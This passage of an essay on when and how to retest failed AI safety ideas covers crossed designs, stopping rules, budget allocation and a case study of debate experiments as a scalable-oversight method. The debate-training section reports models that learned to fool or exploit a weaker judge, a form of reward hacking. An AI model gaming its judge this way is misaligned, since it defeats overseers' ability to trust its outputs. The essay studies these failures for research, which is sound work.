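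The crossed design changes confidence in any one idea only slightly. Suppose nobody knows whether the fellow is strong or weak, so the failure has left confidence in tone balancing at 12%. The fellow then tests an established way of reducing sycophancy. Confidence in tone balancing should fall to 10% if that method works and rise to 14% if it doesn't. If an experienced team instead repeated the full tone balancing project, confidence would fall from 12% to 4% if the repeat failed and rise to 66% if it succeeded.

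The crossed design is more useful to a training program, which can use it to measure how sensitive newcomers' tests are. The program would need a fair number of newcomers. If 3 out of 10 get the established method to work, the sensitivity of their tests could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. If 12 out of 40 do, the range is 17% to 47%.

The established idea has to be one that works. Many Labs 4, a psychology project with 21 labs and 2,220 participants, tested whether involving the original authors makes a replication more likely to succeed. The labs tried to replicate a classic finding that reminders of death make people defend their worldview more strongly. The effect didn't appear with or without the original authors' involvement, so the project could not show whether their involvement helps, as the Center for Open Science reported.

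### Fixing the idea and the stopping rule in advance

The second team should start from a written description of the idea, or it may test a different one. For tone balancing, the description would specify how to balance the conversations and rule out any other change to the training, but leave the learning rate and the number of conversations open. Before the work starts, the mentor should agree that a failure of this version would count against the idea.

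If the funder wants to know whether the idea is good, the second team should have whatever time, compute and models it needs. If the funder wants to know whether experience made the difference, the team should have the same 360 hours, budget and small model as the fellow. One repeat can't test both well, and most funders will care more about the idea.

The second team should also write its own code before reading the fellow's, so that it doesn't inherit a hidden mistake. Comparing the two versions afterwards may show what went wrong the first time.

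The plan needs a positive control and an agreed reading of each possible result. If a fall in sycophancy of 5 percentage points would be useful, the mentor, the funder and the team could agree on these rules:

| Result | What happens next |
|---|---|
| A method known to work has no effect in this setup | No verdict on the idea, and one chance to repair the setup |
| The known method works, and the data rule out a 5-point fall from tone balancing | Work on this version ends |
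| The known method works, but the data are too noisy to tell | The team spends a reserved sum on more tests, then the work ends unless it finds a clear effect |
| Sycophancy clearly falls, and the model still agrees with true statements | A third team tries to confirm the result |

The team should get only one repair. If the control fails again, the idea is still untested, but the funder has learned that this team can't test it at a reasonable price.

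A plan like this doesn't have to delay the work. In their study of AI-written programs, Ning and colleagues fixed the last of their selection choices 73 seconds before the new final evaluation began. They also labeled the analyses they thought of later, so readers can tell which ones the results could have influenced.

### More implementations or more runs

The second team has to divide its budget between writing new implementations of the idea and running each one several times. More runs average out the luck of a random seed, but every run of one program shares that program's mistakes. Ning and colleagues apply a standard statistical rule for the number of runs that gives the most precise average:

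runs per implementation = (spread between runs ÷ spread between implementations) × √(cost of an implementation ÷ cost of a run)

The spreads are standard deviations. Suppose a new implementation of tone balancing costs $8,000, mostly in researchers' time, and each training run costs $200. Implementations differ by 3 percentage points, and runs of the same implementation differ by 1.5. The rule gives 0.5 × √40, or about three runs per implementation.

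With $43,000, the team can afford five implementations with three runs each, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points for the average. Spending the same money on one implementation with 175 runs would give a standard error of about 3 points. The 175 runs would precisely estimate the average for that program, but that could still be far from the average for the idea.

In Ning and colleagues' experiments, writing and checking a program took only 2.6 to 3.7 times as long as running it once. A second run would have been worthwhile only if that ratio had been above about 13 for agents under tight limits, or 9.5 for those with more freedom, so one run per program was the best choice. People write code much more slowly than agents, so extra runs are more worthwhile for them. These figures come from small classification tasks and one family of AI models, so a team should estimate its own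 spreads from a few early runs.

The rule also assumes that the implementations are independent. Five implementations that all use the same faulty set of conversations will give a precise result, but it won't measure what the test was meant to measure.

A funder with several failed ideas can save money by concentrating on the most promising ones. Ning and colleagues simulated writing one program for each of four ideas, then four more for each of the top two, which takes 12 programs instead of 20. With the freer agents, the chosen idea fell short of the best one by 0.32 points of accuracy on average, compared with 0.27 for all 20 programs and 0.41 for the first four. With the tightly limited agents, four programs did as well as 20. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and the differences are small.

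### Reading the two results together

The funder should expect the repeat to fail. Starting from 16%, an experienced team has about an 84% chance of finding nothing, mostly because the idea is probably bad. These are the possible pairs of results, if the two tests are independent:

| Newcomer's test | Experienced team's test | Confidence, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | 6% |
| Fails | Succeeds | 73% |
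| Succeeds | Fails | 28% |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 95% |

When one team succeeds and the other fails, the experienced team's result is stronger evidence about the idea, whether that result is a success or a failure. The two possible mixed results therefore support very different conclusions, and treating either as a draw would be a mistake.

If the experts succeed after a newcomer fails, that doesn't prove the newcomer failed because they were less skilled. There is still a 27% chance that the idea is bad and the experts' result is false. Even when an idea is good, two equally skilled teams with a sensitivity of 0.7 will get opposite results 42% of the time. A funder who initially thought the newcomer was equally likely to be as good as the experts or much weaker should raise the probability of "much weaker" only from 50% to 64% after seeing this pair of results.

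The results may not conflict. If the fellow measured sycophancy with 200 questions before training and 200 after, the 1-point fall has a margin of error of almost 10 points. A 6-point fall in the repeat would be well within that margin. Comparing effect sizes along with their margins of error avoids mistaking such a difference for a disagreement.

Retrying many failed ideas will also produce some false successes. At a false-success rate of 5%, retrying 20 bad ideas yields one false success on average, with a 64% chance of at least one. If 16% of the 20 are good, the funder can expect about 2.3 real successes and 0.8 false ones. Anyone who hears about the successes should also hear how many ideas the funder retried. Another experienced team could test just the successes fairly cheaply, since there would be about three. A second success would raise confidence in an idea from 73% to 97%.

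### How debate went from failure to success

Experiments on debate, in which two sides argue and a less informed judge decides who is right, went from failure to success within two years. They are a useful check on how much such a reversal reveals about the people who ran the experiments.

Both early failures came from an established group at New York University. In the first, Parrish and colleagues gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story of around 5,000 words. Quotes from the story helped the workers choose the right answer, but adding hired writers' arguments for each answer didn't help further. The researchers suspected that each side needed a chance to answer the other, so they added counter-arguments in the second experiment. They also kept the better half of a pool of 32 judges and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. The arguments still didn't help.

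The first success, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), came from two of the same researchers and five new colleagues. Most of the debaters were students from the university's debate team. Judges saw only the quotes that the debaters chose to show them, could ask questions, and decided when to stop. Judges were right more often after a debate than after consultancy, a comparison in which a single advisor argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Debate had no benefit when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

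A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues succeeded with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used a newer version of GPT-4, had it write 16 versions of each argument, and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive.

| Study | Debaters | What judges could see of the story | Correct with debate | Correct in the comparison |
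|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, second experiment | Hired writers | All of it, for up to 5 minutes | 72% | 75% with quotes only |
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly student debaters | Quotes only | 84% | 74% with one advisor |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotes only | 78% | 80% with one advisor |
| Khan and colleagues | Newer GPT-4, best of 16 | Quotes only | 88% | 78% with one advisor, 60% unaided |

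The later teams were not obviously more experienced than the early ones, as they should have been if weak teams had caused the early failures. A PhD student led the 2024 project, and Khan and colleagues included two MATS fellows, who ran the experiments with AI judges and human judges. Samuel Bowman, a senior member of the NYU group, worked on all four studies, and Ethan Perez worked on both the first failure and the 2024 success. The 2024 project resembles the option of adding experts to a newcomer's team and is a good example of how well that can work.

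This doesn't show that newcomers are better at this, either. The 2024 team had stronger models, advisors who had seen earlier versions fail, and enough money for over a thousand hours of human judging. Michael and colleagues' project took nearly a year. Experience with this particular kind of experiment may have helped a lot, but too many other things changed to tell.

Michael and colleagues name three differences from the 2022 experiments: longer debates, questions from the judge, and a story that judges couldn't read for themselves. The debaters and the baseline also changed. The 2022 arguments were compared with helpful quotes, while the later debates were compared with an advisor who was wrong half the time, which is easier to beat. The unaided judges in the 2024 study had no quotes either, so part of the jump from 60% to 88% may come from the quotes.

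The best clue to what mattered comes from *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which tested AI debaters and AI judges on nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but had little or no advantage on the other tasks. The same researchers ran every task, so their experience can't explain the difference. Hiding the story from the judges probably explains a large part of the change after 2022, although people may not judge debates as AI models do.

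Debate can help judges even without a hidden text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates between AI systems about COVID-19 claims raised people's accuracy from 63% to 70%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on unfamiliar scientific topics in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, while consultancy did not improve it. The gain from debate is large, but about half the judges were meant to start with a false belief about the topic, and guessing would have given 50%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance.

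Back-and-forth argument has not proved to be the missing ingredient either, though Parrish and colleagues thought it might be. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from debates between AI models about code and logic problems, the judges did just as well with a single critique.

Experienced teams still disagree about using debate to train models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge and its accuracy fell. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy by about 2 percentage points, and accuracy held up as training went on. A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues found that the critic learned to exploit the judge. The two setups differed, which may or may not explain the disagreement. Kenton and colleagues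 point out that the other team's model had nearly mastered its problems before training, and they think this led the team to weaken the model by restricting how much it could reason.

One setting also determined whether Kenton and colleagues' own project succeeded. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored long answers. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this. A team with only ten weeks might have run out of time before finding this fix and reported that debate training doesn't work.

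Isolating any one cause would require changing one thing at a time, for example by showing the student debaters' arguments to judges who could also skim the story for 90 seconds. Debate about a hidden text could now serve as the established idea in a crossed design. A newcomer could test it, since Anthony Fleming reproduced the 2024 result with very little compute as a project for an introductory course.

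### Excusing failures forever

The formula for a repeat's expected gain limits how many times a test should be repeated, even if a mentor wants to keep trying. If a test costs $150,000 and has a sensitivity of 0.7, a $2 million idea is worth testing only while confidence in it is above about 11%. Confidence is 6% after the experienced team's failure, so the funder should stop. Another test would be worth its cost only if the idea were worth at least $3.7 million, or at least $11 million after a second failure by an experienced team.

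Each excuse should also lead to a prediction that could fail. Parrish and colleagues did this well when they tested their own explanation for the first failure, the lack of counter-arguments. They reported that adding counter-arguments didn't help, so their absence was no longer an easy excuse.

A stopping rule should end work only on the version the team tested. A rule written in 2022 could reasonably have ended work on short written arguments for judges who can skim the text. The later results show that ending all work on debate would have been a mistake.

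An experienced team with a sensitivity of 0.7 will still miss 30% of the good ideas it retests, but spending the money elsewhere can uncover more good ideas.

### Commitment to someone else's idea

Experts may not try very hard to make a stranger's idea work, and might use the default settings, see no effect and go back to their own research. If that lowers their sensitivity from 0.7 to 0.4, a failure leaves confidence in the idea at 11% instead of 6%, and the idea has to be worth $2.3 million to justify the repeat. If the expert is famous, readers would then take the second null result as much stronger evidence than it is.

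Too much commitment is also a problem. If a team's strong desire for the repeat to succeed raises its false-success rate from 5% to 15%, a success leaves confidence at 48% instead of 73%.

The funder can divide the work to get some of the benefit of commitment without the bias. The mentor, who wants the idea to succeed, suggests settings and reads the code before the final runs. The experts run the tests, and someone with no stake in the idea scores the results without knowing which model had the new training. The plan can also set a minimum effort, such as trying three learning rates and tuning tone balancing as much as the established method.

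Letting experts choose what they work on also helps, but if they pick the ideas themselves, they will pick ones they already believe in, which again confounds the comparison between ideas and teams. A funder with a list of failed ideas could instead let experts choose a topic and randomly assign them an idea within that topic, as Si and colleagues did. Experts will also have less reason to give up early or hunt for a success if they know in advance that they can publish the result either way.
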